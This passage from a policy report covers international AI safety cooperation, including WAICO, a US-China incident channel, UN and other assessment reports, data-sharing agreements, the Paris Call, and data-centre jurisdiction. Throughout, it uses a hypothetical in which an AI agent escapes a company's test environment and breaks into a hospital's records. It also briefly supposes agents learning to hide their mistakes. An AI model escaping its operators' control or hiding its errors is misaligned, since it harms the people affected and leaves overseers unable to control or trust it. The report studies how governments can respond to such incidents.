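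The signatories' reasons for joining suggest that they expect to exchange know-how, with some trade promotion. Kazakhstan wanted access to a forum for exchanging best practice and a way to catch up technologically. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian products and expertise in foreign markets. Such an exchange has little in common with a system in which governments tell one another about failures, and the summaries contain no rules on protecting confidential data.

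The states that signed two weeks after the ceremony still counted as founding members of WAICO, so China evidently kept the founding round open, and it continues to invite others. The summaries don't describe how a state would join later or mention any observer status. For now, a non-member that wanted to attend a WAICO meeting without joining would probably have to ask the Chinese government.

### Is the WAICO agreement in force?

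Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the way it specifies. If it specifies none, all the states that negotiated it must consent to be bound. Most multilateral treaties set the number of states that must consent. China and Russia are the only two of WAICO's 38 founding members known to have completed domestic approval, so the agreement would be in force only if that number were very low or other states had approved it without much publicity.

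The main evidence that the agreement is in force is Klerk.ru's statement that both it and Russia's decree accepting it take effect on 26 November 2026. Vesti.ru (2026), a Russian state news site, reported the decree on 18 November and said that the foreign ministry was to notify China, the depositary (the government that keeps the agreement and records each state's consent). Russian government acts often take effect seven days after publication, which would put the decree's effective date at about 26 November. The likeliest explanation is that Klerk.ru applied the decree's date to the agreement as well.

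China's statements fit this reading. The business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that on 9 November China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still described ratification as helping to prepare the organisation. The next day, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also described preparations for full operations. The agreement was therefore more likely than not still awaiting entry into force at the end of November. The clause on entry into force and the list of consents China keeps as depositary would together settle the matter.

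For a potential dialogue partner, the practical side of this is more pressing than the legal side. If the evaluation network's coordinator wanted to propose joint work on testing in Swahili or Indonesian, it would need a counterpart authorized to reply for 38 governments. Until WAICO has a working secretariat with that mandate, any dialogue with it will largely be with the Chinese government.

### States with a seat in both camps

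Several WAICO signatories also take part in Western-led groupings. Kenya is the most unusual case because it belongs to the evaluation network. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Georgia signed the convention in September 2024, nearly two years before it signed up to WAICO. Serbia, another founding member, has been active in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, now joined with the OECD, and hosted the partnership's 2024 summit in Belgrade.

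| WAICO signatory | Link to a Western-led grouping | What it could pass between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Member of the evaluation network | Published methods; findings from joint tests if the partners consent |
| Georgia | Signatory of the Council of Europe convention | Little until the convention is in force; afterwards, if Georgia ratifies, information exchanged under Article 25 that the parties agree to share |
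| Serbia | Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence | Policy experience and project results |
| Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa | OECD Key Partners | Policy data and open committee papers, where they take part |
| China | OECD Key Partner | The same |

No state that belongs to both groupings is known to carry safety information between them. Such a state has reasons to be careful, because each group would value it as a source but wonder what it was telling the other. The third-party rule also limits what it can pass on. Another obstacle is that different ministries often handle different memberships, so the diplomat who signs a treaty in Shanghai may never have met the engineer who attends a testing workshop.

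Kenya could still relay safety warnings to Tanzania, which has signed the WAICO agreement and where Swahili is also widely spoken. Suppose Kenya's engineers learned through a joint test that a popular model's safeguards fail much more often in Swahili than in English. With the other institutes' consent, Kenya could send Tanzania a warning that names the model and the kind of harm but leaves out the prompts. Tanzania's health ministry would then know not to use that model in a patient helpline, and an attacker who saw the warning would learn little. Such a relay depends on the goodwill of one small institute, so it is a poor substitute for direct contact between the two bodies.

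A newer grouping created another division among states in mid-November 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (VOA, 2026). The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. India and the Emirates have thus made a commitment to the American side on technology security without joining the evaluation network. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with China.

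### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither the talks nor the agreement created a way to report an accident.

The two governments went further in September 2026. On 25 September, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The channel's purpose is narrow. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese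 vice-premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis.

By mid-November the arrangement was not yet operating, and senior officials were still contacting one another directly. VOA gives no reason for the delay, and two months is not long for a new arrangement between rivals. Before the first call, the two sides have to make difficult decisions about what counts as serious, how soon a government must call when it has only partial facts, and which office receives calls at night. A government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness, and perhaps a capability that the other side didn't know about.

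A line also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Defense Secretary. A technical channel between agencies that deal with AI might be more likely to stay open during a political quarrel than a line between ministers, particularly if the two sides use it for routine tests and minor incidents. If they reserve it for emergencies, they will first use it when relations are at their worst.

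The strongest reason for having the channel is that an AI agent's attack can look like a state's. Suppose the company in the hospital case is American and the hospital is in Chengdu. Chinese technicians would see an intrusion from abroad and might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. A short message could prevent a dangerous mistake by explaining that a commercial test went wrong, that no government ordered it, and that the company has shut the agent down, and by listing the addresses to block. The message would not include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or explain how the agent escaped. China might not believe it, but could check the addresses and see whether the intrusion stopped.

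The next opportunity was the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet on 19 November. According to VOA, Bessent said the previous week that the two sides would use the APEC talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced AI. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse. These plans were announced before the meeting and don't show what it produced. But if the two sides still had to work out the warning mechanism in November, the September announcement had settled the principle and left most of the details open.

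A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. If an American AI agent running in a Gulf data centre hacked a hospital in Nairobi, neither power would have to tell Kenya. The two governments could agree to warn affected countries, perhaps through the UN, but their announced aim is to avoid a crisis between themselves.

### Forums open to every state

The UN is the obvious place to include all states, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and may describe policy options but not recommend any. Military uses are outside the mandate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly political meeting for governments and others. The resolution set the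 first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against. American scientists can still serve on the panel, and much of the published research it reviews comes from American companies and universities. But the American government is less likely to act on findings from a body it voted against.

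The panel's preliminary report (2026) appeared in July. Its summary describes the analysis as "balanced", meaning that it weighs empirical data without undue optimism or pessimism. It calls AI's potential benefits enormous, citing sustainable development and health. That emphasis suits a body whose readers include many governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about a laboratory accident. It also gives those governments a reason to keep reading when the report turns to risks.

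The International AI Safety Report does similar work with fewer states and a narrower subject. Britain started it after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty invited countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The EU, the OECD and the UN also nominated members. The advisers comment on drafts, while Bengio and an independent team of writers decide on the text. A second edition followed in February 2026.

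Both reports draw on published evidence, so no government has to hand over confidential data. This is the main reason so many can take part. However, a new flaw in a model's safeguards would reach the reports only after someone had described it publicly, probably months later, so neither could have helped the hospital's technicians. The reports are more useful for later discussions among officials. If officials in Riyadh, Tokyo and Beijing have all commented on the same account of how an AI system might escape its operators' control, they can argue about a particular incident without first arguing about whether such a thing is possible.

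The two reports overlap, and a small ministry may wonder which to follow. The UN panel has the better claim to speak for all countries. The International AI Safety Report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, so it tends to cover them in more detail. Neither report replaces an incident database or an emergency contact.

### The dispute over including China

One reason to include China in safety exchanges is how much an exchange without it would miss. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to KBC's report. Their models are used abroad, as are American models whose faults could harm people in China. If engineers in Hangzhou discover that a common training method makes agents conceal their mistakes, developers in California need to know, whatever they think of the Chinese government.

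Those who favour engagement can also point to a Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It presents itself as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and has no large laboratory of its own. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that its main role so far was to represent China in international discussions. This makes it a good place to find experts who want to talk. It is much less clear whether it could commit the government to anything or obtain an incident log from an unwilling company.

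The objections concern two separate problems, leakage and rivalry. The risk of leakage comes from particular documents. A method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may also help someone build a model that plans better ones, and a Chinese laboratory could not easily refuse if its own security services asked for the method. Rivalry would remain even if nothing leaked. Each government wants its companies to lead, and may suspect that the other side is using safety talks to slow them down or to learn how far ahead they are.

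Policy has recently hardened on both counts. The signatories of the November supply-chain declaration promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technologies. Six of them (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) make up more than half of the evaluation network. The US State Department had said that the wider initiative behind the declaration was not meant to isolate any one country. VOA reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field. It would be strange for the six governments to admit a Chinese institute to their internal discussions of model weaknesses a few months after signing the declaration.

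*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) argues that the security risks of cooperation between rivals depend on the area of research, so cooperation need not be all or nothing. The paper considers how far joint work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking what another party is doing with AI without having to trust it, and shared protocols include common procedures for handling risks.

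Rival states can research verification methods together without carrying out sensitive inspections of each other's facilities. They can design a method for confirming how many chips are running in a building and test it at a site that contains no secrets. Both sides need to examine the method closely, since neither government will rely on a device that only the other understands. An agreed form for reporting incidents is even easier to share, because a blank form reveals almost nothing.

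The same questions help to sort the American and Chinese plans for Shenzhen. Warnings about accidents can be brief and need not explain how an attack worked. "Ways of testing advanced AI" covers much more. The two countries can safely discuss how many times to repeat a test or how to report uncertainty, and some of this is already public. They cannot safely discuss the tasks used to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, or techniques for drawing out abilities that a model's developer has tried to suppress.

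This reply addresses concerns about leakage better than concerns about rivalry. A list of safe subjects will not persuade a government that regards any Chinese gain as its own loss, and even harmless talks give China standing that some Western politicians would prefer to deny it. Also, if Chinese officials joined the evaluation network's internal meetings, the other members would probably speak less candidly, which would make the network less useful. That is a good argument against Chinese membership, but a much weaker one against a separate dialogue in which the network's members decide beforehand what to bring.

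## Agreements for sharing data with non-members

Officials who handle incident reports need written rules on what they may send and what a recipient may do with it. A list of safe subjects works for a meeting, where someone from each side can object if the discussion strays, but incident reports arrive between meetings, and the officials who open them may never have attended one.

The usual agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a signed text that records what both sides intend and normally has no legal force. The United States and Britain signed one for their AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024. The institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing models, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. Allies can keep such a text short because older agreements between them already cover the handling of secrets. A body and a non-member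 rarely have similar agreements, so their memorandum has to cover more.

### Scope, contacts, format and deadlines

Small differences in the wording of the scope clause can change which events the agreement covers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. The hospital break-in fits that definition. If engineers had stopped the same agent just after it left its test environment, before it reached anyone's server, the event would probably not fit, although other developers could learn almost as much from it. An agreement meant to cover near misses should therefore name them separately.

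Most governments will want to exclude military systems from an agreement, and a country whose police are investigating a break-in may want to hold back evidence until a trial. A blanket exception for national security would be much wider, since a government could apply it to almost any cyberattack. Better wording would let the government withhold details but still require it to send a basic warning.

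Each side then names a contact point. This should be an office with a duty rota, because individual officials change jobs, and it needs the authority to question companies. Many countries already have a computer emergency response team to deal with cyberattacks, which is a sensible default. These teams know how to handle an intrusion at any hour and have their own networks, such as the worldwide Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). However, their staff may not be able to interpret an AI agent's logs, so a country with an AI institute should list that too.

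The obvious starting point for the format is the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident. According to the World Internet Conference, the framework proposes compatible information elements but lets countries adapt them to their own policies. The study suggests drawing on it and lists a few common fields: a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. Non-members can use the framework without any status at the OECD.

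If countries are free to adapt the form, their entries may not be comparable. For example, one country might grade "severity" by the number of people hurt and another by the money lost. The parties would benefit from agreeing on definitions for five or six fields and leaving the others optional.

Deadlines should depend on severity. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the EU's AI Office, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A government that waits for such a report before writing its own will take longer. Under an agreement with a non-member, a government could have 24 hours from learning of the event to send a first notice containing only the time, the type of incident and a telephone number. A fuller report could follow in two weeks. The sender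 must be free to correct the first notice without penalty, or its lawyers will want to check every word, delaying it.

### Limits on the recipient

A permitted-use clause allows the recipient to use a report to protect its own systems, warn its hospitals and improve its tests. It bars the recipient from giving the report to a domestic competitor of the company concerned. Most versions also bar the recipient from using the report as evidence in court against whoever supplied it. Companies will care a great deal about this last rule, because engineers will write less frankly if they expect their reports to be used in a lawsuit.

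Attacks are the hardest use of shared data to prevent. A government that learns of an unfixed flaw in hospital software can warn its hospitals, pass the flaw to its intelligence service, or do both. The sender would have little chance of finding out. Holding back the details until the software's maker has issued a fix therefore offers better protection than a clause forbidding attacks.

Under the third-party rule, a recipient may pass on a report only with the supplier's consent, and the rule applies each time the report is shared. Suppose the company in country A gives its logs to the AI institute in country C on condition that they stay there. The institute may not send them to the international body or to a non-member until the company agrees. If the company's lawyers take three weeks to answer, the warning is delayed by that long.

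Two measures can reduce the delay this rule causes. The first is a time limit. If the supplier does not object to a redacted version within, say, two working days, the recipient may send it. The second is to settle consent at the start by marking each document with how far it may travel. Cybersecurity teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red restricts a document to the named recipients. Amber allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with clients who need to know, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. A supplier could mark a one-page summary green and the logs behind it red, and the recipient could then share the summary within that community without asking for permission.

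Neither device helps if the recipient's own law requires disclosure. In many countries, courts, parliaments and journalists can obtain government papers, and a government cannot waive their right to do so in a memorandum. The recipient should declare such laws before it receives the first report, so that the sender can decide what to leave out.

A security standard covers who may open the files, where they are stored, whether the recipient encrypts them and how quickly it must report a breach of its systems. The sender usually cannot inspect any of this, but it can send a harmless document first to see how the recipient handles it, or show sensitive material on a screen at its embassy without handing over a copy. A small ministry may fail the standard only because it lacks money, and it could still receive the green summaries while it improves its security.

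Trade secrets and personal data need separate treatment because the sender may have legal duties to other people. For trade secrets, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. An agreement with a non-member could serve as that arrangement. Personal data are easier to handle because the sender can remove them by default, and should, since a foreign hospital can defend itself without knowing whose records an intruder opened.

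### Reciprocity and termination

Requiring one report for each report received would stop non-members from reading reports without filing any, and might suit two countries with many AI companies, but it would shut out a small state that uses imported models and detects one incident in three years. The agreement can instead require each side to send every qualifying report it has, however few, and to tell the sender what it did with each warning. This feedback takes little effort to give, and without it the sender has no evidence that anyone acted.

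A non-member state that hosts data centers can share more than reports of its own incidents, because the data center operators can trace an attack to the customer whose account was used. If the host state will not sign a data-sharing agreement, a state that exports chips to it may get some of the same data by making incident reporting a condition of export.

A termination clause usually sets a notice period for leaving and allows immediate suspension after a serious breach. Confidentiality duties must continue after the agreement ends, or a recipient could leave in order to publish the data. The clause may also require the recipient to destroy its copies. Nobody can verify that all digital copies have been destroyed, so a sender should assume that it cannot take back anything it sends.

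### One report, field by field

This example returns to the hospital case, with invented details. Country C's AI institute wants to warn country D, a non-member that had no part in the incident. D's hospitals run the same patient-records software, and one of its ministries uses the same AI model. The company in A was testing an agent built on another firm's model and has already given C its logs under the third-party rule. The maker of the records software expects to release a fix in ten days.

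| Field | What C knows | What D receives | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Duty officer at C's institute | The same | Sent |
| Time | 3 March, 02:14 to 05:40 | Early March, for about three hours | Generalised |
| Victim | The hospital's name | "A large hospital" | Generalised |
| Software | Product and version | The same | Sent |
| Flaw | The exact request that opens the database | The type of flaw, and a setting that blocks it | Generalised until the fix is out |
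| Source of attack | 14 network addresses in country B | The same | Sent |
| Model | Name and version | The same, if the company consents | Sent |
| Escape from the test | Every step, from the company's logs | "Through a badly configured network connection", if the company consents | Generalised |
| Instructions and transcript | Complete | Nothing | Withheld |
| Company running the test | Name | Nothing | Withheld |
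| Patients | Names and records opened | "About 40,000 patients" | Generalised |
| Harm | Two operations postponed, nobody hurt | The same | Sent |
| Countermeasures | Addresses blocked, setting changed | The same | Sent |
| Doubts | C is unsure whether the agent copied any files | The same | Sent |

D's technicians can act on this version the same evening by changing the setting, blocking the addresses and searching their own records for earlier visits from those addresses. They lose mostly detail that would satisfy their curiosity or help a competitor. The row on the flaw is the difficult one, because a skilled attacker who knows which setting blocks the attack might work out the flaw in a few days. The redacted report is therefore less dangerous than the full one but still carries some risk.

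Country B, where the data centre is located, would need a different version. The name of the records software would be of little use to it, but it would need the exact times and addresses to identify the tenant using the chips. C's institute therefore has to consider what each recipient can do before deciding what to cut, because a single redacted version for all non-members would serve some of them badly.

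### When sending is worth it

C can compare the two versions with a simple rule. Sending is worthwhile if

chance of use × harm avoided > chance of a leak × cost of a leak + cost of handling.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that D acts on the report and a 10% chance that it leaks. The full report would avoid 100 units of harm if D used it and cause 200 if it leaked. Handling either version counts as 5 units of harm. The net value of sending the full report is 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 5 = 5. The redacted report would avoid 80 units if D used it and cause 40 if it leaked, so its net value is 0.3 × 80 − 0.1 × 40 − 5 = 15. Both are worth sending, but the redacted one is better.

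These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but varying them shows what would change the answer. With the other values fixed, the full report becomes the better choice if the chance of a leak is below 3.75%, which might describe a close ally. Above 12.5%, the full report does more harm than good, while the redacted one stays worthwhile up to 47.5%. Whether a fix for the software is available matters as much as the recipient's discretion, because a fix reduces the harm from a leak of the full report. If that harm falls below 100, C should send the full report even to a recipient that leaks one time in ten.

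The chance that D will act on the report is easy to overlook. If it is only 10% because no one in D can change the setting, both versions have a negative net value. Training a technician in D would then do more good than any change to the report. Redaction also takes an expert's time, which is left out of the example because 5 is subtracted for handling in both cases. If careful editing added another 10 for the redacted version, the two versions would have equal value.

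The rule also treats each report as a single event, although sharing one report affects later sharing. A warning that D finds useful makes D more likely to send one back, and a leak would make C's companies less willing to talk to their own institute. The company's consent is a separate requirement. If the company refuses to let the model's name go to D, C should leave the name out even if the calculation supports sending it, because the company will probably share less next time if C ignores its condition.

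### How many countries do this

The World Internet Conference study gives the best available picture of how common cross-border sharing is, though it doesn't count agreements separately. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and places each in one of five tiers, describing those in the top two as having "relatively stable arrangements". Seven countries reach the top two tiers for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. Fourteen do so for taking part in international mechanisms and standards work, which suggests that governments find it much easier to join this work than to share risk information.

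To be one of the seven countries in tier A, a country must have joined a multinational exercise involving AI since January 2024. It must also have either an information-sharing arrangement with another country that explicitly covers AI, or a warning or piece of guidance that it issued jointly with a foreign institution. A country can therefore be in tier A without a sharing agreement, and one that has signed an agreement but has not joined an exercise is in tier B. So at least seven of the countries have taken part in an exercise, but the number with an AI-specific sharing agreement could be higher or lower than seven.

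The result for incident reporting is similar, with six of 24 in the top tiers. Tier A requires an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and a published record of the authorities receiving or handling one. The indicator's title mentions near misses, but a country can reach tier A without covering them.

The researchers worked from public documents, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists, and checked them up to 31 August 2026. They counted only arrangements that mention AI, so a general agreement on cyberattacks did not qualify even if two countries would use it for a break-in by an AI agent. They credited EU regulations to France, Germany and Italy individually. They recorded "No" where they found no evidence of an arrangement, but acknowledge that one might exist. Close allies are likely to have secret or unpublished agreements, so the study probably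 understates exchange among them.

The sample limits what one can conclude about non-members of any body. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are lower-middle- or low-income. The researchers chose countries partly because information about them was available, and they warn against extending the findings to other countries. Countries with less public information probably have fewer arrangements, so the worldwide share is likely to be lower than seven in 24. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and assessed China along with its rivals, but the published criteria let others check the tiers.

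### Three texts open to any willing state

Activity increased just after the cut-off date. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on AI programs getting past testing safeguards. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also calls for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It does not define "serious" or specify who should receive the reports. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding and sets up no agency or testing regime.

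Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Japan was not among them. Nine more countries had signed by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

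The list includes half of the evaluation network's ten members (counting the EU through the Commission), three WAICO signatories (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa), and the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to neither body. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said when explaining his signature that one aim was to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

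Wong followed this up on 28 October, after an online leaders' meeting hosted by the Finnish and Norwegian initiators, by proposing that interested countries begin with a pilot to develop and test secure ways of sharing incident reports. The pilot would draw on governments, businesses and other organisations that use advanced models, and would include near misses, which Wong noted aviation investigators study to prevent crashes. This is the closest of the 2026 proposals to a data-sharing agreement, but the states that join will still have to write the clauses.

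The third text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Press reports differ on whether Japan signed. The Canadian broadcaster Global News named Japan among the governments that endorsed the call. The Canadian prime minister's office listed six states, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan probably took part without signing, since the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the same six signatories and lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone among the countries whose leaders took part. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could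 take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Ten companies signed too, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Hugging Face also signed, so the Paris Call's signatories include both the company whose agents carried out the July break-in and the company they broke into. Having companies sign matters because they hold most of the logs. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that the governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta. An American developer can therefore promise early warnings to the signatories even though its own government has not joined.

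The Paris Call's signatories plan a public repository of non-sensitive information from AI risk assessments, in a standard format that lets readers compare models. They also want early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to the text quoted by Global News. An AI control incident is one in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. Macron described the aim as better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, in a post that appears in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

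The repository would help non-members most, because anyone could read it without signing. Before buying a model, a health ministry could check what the developer had found out about it. But the repository would contain risk assessments, and the hospital's technicians needed a warning about an attack in progress. That warning would have to come from the early-warning system, and a state outside the Paris Call is not guaranteed a place on its mailing list.

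### The objection that none of this binds anyone

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Paris Call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews reported that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, criticised the September statement in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, arguing that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already hold developers liable by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking.

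Both critics are right about companies. A developer has strong reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, and a voluntary promise gives it little reason to disclose one. National law can compel a company to report, but it cannot compel foreign governments, and neither can a binding treaty they refuse to sign. A regulator with enforcement powers at home therefore still needs voluntary exchange to warn, for example, a hospital in another country.

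Wong answers that a pilot would show what works and "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework". This is plausible, because a government that has never shared an incident report with Kazakhstan or the Emirates can only guess what would happen to the report. A year of small exchanges would give it some experience to go on.

Participants may send only old, harmless cases, and the pilot would then look like a success because nothing in it was worth leaking. To prevent this, the organisers could ask each country for at least one incident less than a month old and one near miss at a domestic company. They could also record how often a recipient changed something because of a report and how often a report turned up where it should not have. Even a rough count would give officials better estimates of the chances of use and of a leak than the 30% and 10% invented above.

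## What can be known about data centres in a state that has not joined

Wong's pilot will help only with governments that choose to take part. Country B, which hosted the rented chips in the hospital case, might not. A state that has not joined any agreement owes no reports and need not let foreign officials into its data centres. Companies from any country could be using those data centres to train or run models that other governments would want to know about. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre without the host state's help, but mostly about its size.

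### Large hosts outside the evaluation network

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI hardware, the country had about three-quarters of the total performance of GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15%. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was still using a May 2025 estimate in June 2026, although it described China as working to close the gap and Gulf states as offering energy and capital to attract developers.

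Figures for the wider industry are newer but less specific to AI. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) reports that 20 states or metropolitan areas, 15 of them American, hold 60% of the capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing hold 17%. Much of this capacity stores files and serves websites. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries. Most states that might stay outside an AI agreement therefore have little compute to report, and the difficulty lies with the few that host much more.

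The table lists one site in each of six host states outside the evaluation network. An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Oracle Batam* (all 2026). The other three rows are planned sites from Epoch's older list of GPU clusters, and some of the plans may have changed since.

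| Host state | Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Position dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 473 MW | 584,000 | Unknown | October 2026 |
| China | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei | November 2026 |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam | 72 MW | 84,000 | Oracle | July 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1,000 MW planned, on a 5,000 MW campus | Not yet known | Not yet known | 2025 plan |
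| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Up to 500 MW planned | Not yet known | Not yet known | 2025 plan |
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1,000 MW planned | Not yet known | Not yet known | 2025 plan |

Malaysia probably gets less attention in discussions of AI governance than its place in this table deserves. In one recent edition of Epoch AI's list of data centres, Nusajaya ranked fifth in the world by power, behind four American sites. The industry grew there partly because Singapore stopped the construction of new data centres in 2019. Data centres were using 7% of Singapore's electricity and a lot of water, Fortune (2025) reported, and investors moved across the border to Johor, where land was cheap and power plentiful. The decision by Singapore, a member of the evaluation network, thus helped to send new compute to Malaysia, which is not a member.

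### Who holds which data

Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam involves several companies. DayOne owns the buildings. Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya* describes DayOne as a 2025 spin-off from GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. Oracle, an American company, reportedly leases the buildings. It owns the Nvidia chips inside and sells computing from them to customers, most of whom are not publicly named. Any of those customers might be running a model that another company developed.

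| Layer | Who holds the data at Batam | What they know | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Local authorities and the electricity supplier | Location, permits, size of the power connection, consumption | Indonesia's |
| Building | DayOne | Cooling, power use in each hall, main customer | Indonesia's; DayOne's home state's |
| Chips | Oracle as owner, Nvidia as supplier | Type, number, delivery dates | Indonesia's; American law on the companies and on exports |
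| Operator | Oracle, for the cloud service | Which account rented which machines and when, network traffic | Indonesia's; American |
| Tenant | Oracle's customers | What each job was for, instructions to an AI agent, logs | Each customer's home state's; Indonesia's for what happens there |
| Model developer | Possibly the tenant, possibly another firm | How it trained the model, test results, known faults | The developer's home state's; that of states where it sells the model |

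In the hospital case, investigators would need records from the operator, the tenant and possibly the developer, and none of these companies has to be in the host state.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main legal grounds on which a state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre. The territorial principle covers what happens on the state's soil, and the nationality principle covers its citizens and companies when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. At Batam, Indonesia could therefore demand Oracle's records because the site is in Indonesia, and the United States could demand them because Oracle is American.

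A legal claim to data does not guarantee that a government will get it. Richardson and colleagues point out that access depends on the state's enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments. If Indonesia forbade Oracle to send certain records abroad and an American court ordered it to produce them, Oracle would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

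Host governments also differ in how much information they have asked for. TechNode Global reported that Empyrion Digital, a Singapore-based developer, needed an approved electricity supply agreement and the consent of a data-centre task force before it could build at Nusajaya, Malaysia. The country had a moratorium on data centres at the time, so officials were probably examining applications closely, though they may not have asked about chips.

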